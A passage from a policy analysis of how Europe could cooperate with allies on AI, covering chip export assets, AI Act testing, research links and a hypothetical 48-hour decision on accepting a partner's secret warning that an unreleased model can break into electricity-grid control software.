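A partner that shares secrets will want something in return. Calcara and Meyers list considerable European assets. Besides ASML, these include IMEC, a leading chip research centre in Belgium, and suppliers of the lenses and specialised chemicals needed for advanced chipmaking. In their view, Europe's problem is that it struggles to use these assets together, because its governments issue export licences separately and disagree about China.

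Chip equipment is also difficult to use as a threat. If the Dutch government withheld machines from chipmakers that supply the United States, Europe would soon lack the same chips, and Washington could retaliate with its own export controls. Offering help would work better. American officials worry that advanced chips and stolen models will leak to China through other countries, and Calcara and Meyers argue that agreements with allies would reduce the work of monitoring and auditing this trade. European customs and licensing authorities, which have coordinated export controls on Russia with the United States since 2022, could offer that help in exchange for earlier warnings.

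Market access is hard to use in bargaining because the AI Act sets the conditions for selling a model in Europe, and the Commission cannot waive them for one country's companies as a diplomatic favour. It can offer predictability, for instance by agreeing that a test done with a partner institute will count as evidence under the Act. The developer would then not have to repeat the test, and the partner would have a reason to involve the AI Office early.

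Research is easier to share. Blablová and colleagues mapped the EU's AI links with 12 countries and found that the EU is a sought-after partner, with public supercomputers and more AI professionals per head than the United States or China. Despite those links, the US government cut off access to American models in June.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written independently of the EU institutions, concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. The AI Office's experts recommend working with trusted partners that face similar constraints. Von der Leyen has proposed widening the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance that also covers AI, cybersecurity and economic security. Canada and the EU could then exchange test methods and incident reports, but neither can pass on an early American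 result it has not received.

Calcara and Meyers think a grand agreement on AI with the United States is unrealistic for now. They suggest regular talks, joint risk assessments, and exercises in which both sides plan their response to a possible crisis. The European side would first have to decide who takes part in such an exercise.

### An illustration: 48 hours to answer

In a hypothetical case, a friendly government outside the EU offers Europe a secret test result showing that a company's unreleased model can break into control software used by electricity grids in several member states. The government will send the details on three conditions: only named, cleared people may read them, nobody may use them against the company, and Europe must accept within 48 hours.

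If **the Commission sits alone**, the AI Office takes the call. It needs a cleared expert on duty and a secure room for reading the result. The Commission also has to decide whether it may accept the terms. It could argue that receiving a document is routine work under an existing agreement. But it would be promising not to use information about a company it supervises, and the Council's lawyers could call that a policy choice requiring its approval. The Council took 13 days over the Seoul texts of 2024, even with a shortened procedure. The Commission cannot protect the grids itself, so once it has the result, it must ask the partner's permission to tell the national agencies that can.

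With **the Commission beside member states**, the partner can contact the French or German government instead of the Commission. A national government can accept within hours because it needs nobody else's approval. This form is therefore the most likely to meet the deadline today, but also the most likely to leave someone out. If France accepts and the terms forbid forwarding, Finland may run the same software but not receive the information, while the Commission continues to approve the company's paperwork.

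**A small group of national governments** could hold a secure call on Monday afternoon and answer on Tuesday, if its members had already agreed who decides when they disagree. The group would still have to pass the warning to affected countries outside it. If those countries later learned that the group had known for days, they might not trust it again.

**A separate European institute** fits the partner's conditions best. It would have no power to fine the company, so it could credibly promise not to use the test result for that purpose. Its experts could also judge whether the test was sound, which a diplomat could not. But the institute does not exist yet, and its director would need authority to accept the partner's conditions without asking 27 governments. The institute would also depend on ENISA and the national agencies to reach the grid operators.

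In **a network with a common delegate**, the speed of the answer depends on what the institutes have allowed the delegate to do. The delegate might answer on Monday if allowed to accept first and consult afterwards, but a delegate who has to call every institute first could still be looking for an official with security clearance in some capitals on Wednesday morning, especially in countries that have no institute.

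Whichever form it chose, the Council could remove much of this difficulty in advance by authorising one named official, with a deputy, to accept secret warnings on standard terms. The authorisation would also set out who may read the warnings and how soon the ambassadors must be told. The governments would have to negotiate the text only once, without a deadline. The text would also need a standard condition letting the official tell any member state whose systems are in danger, since a warning is of little use if nobody may pass it to the people who run those systems.
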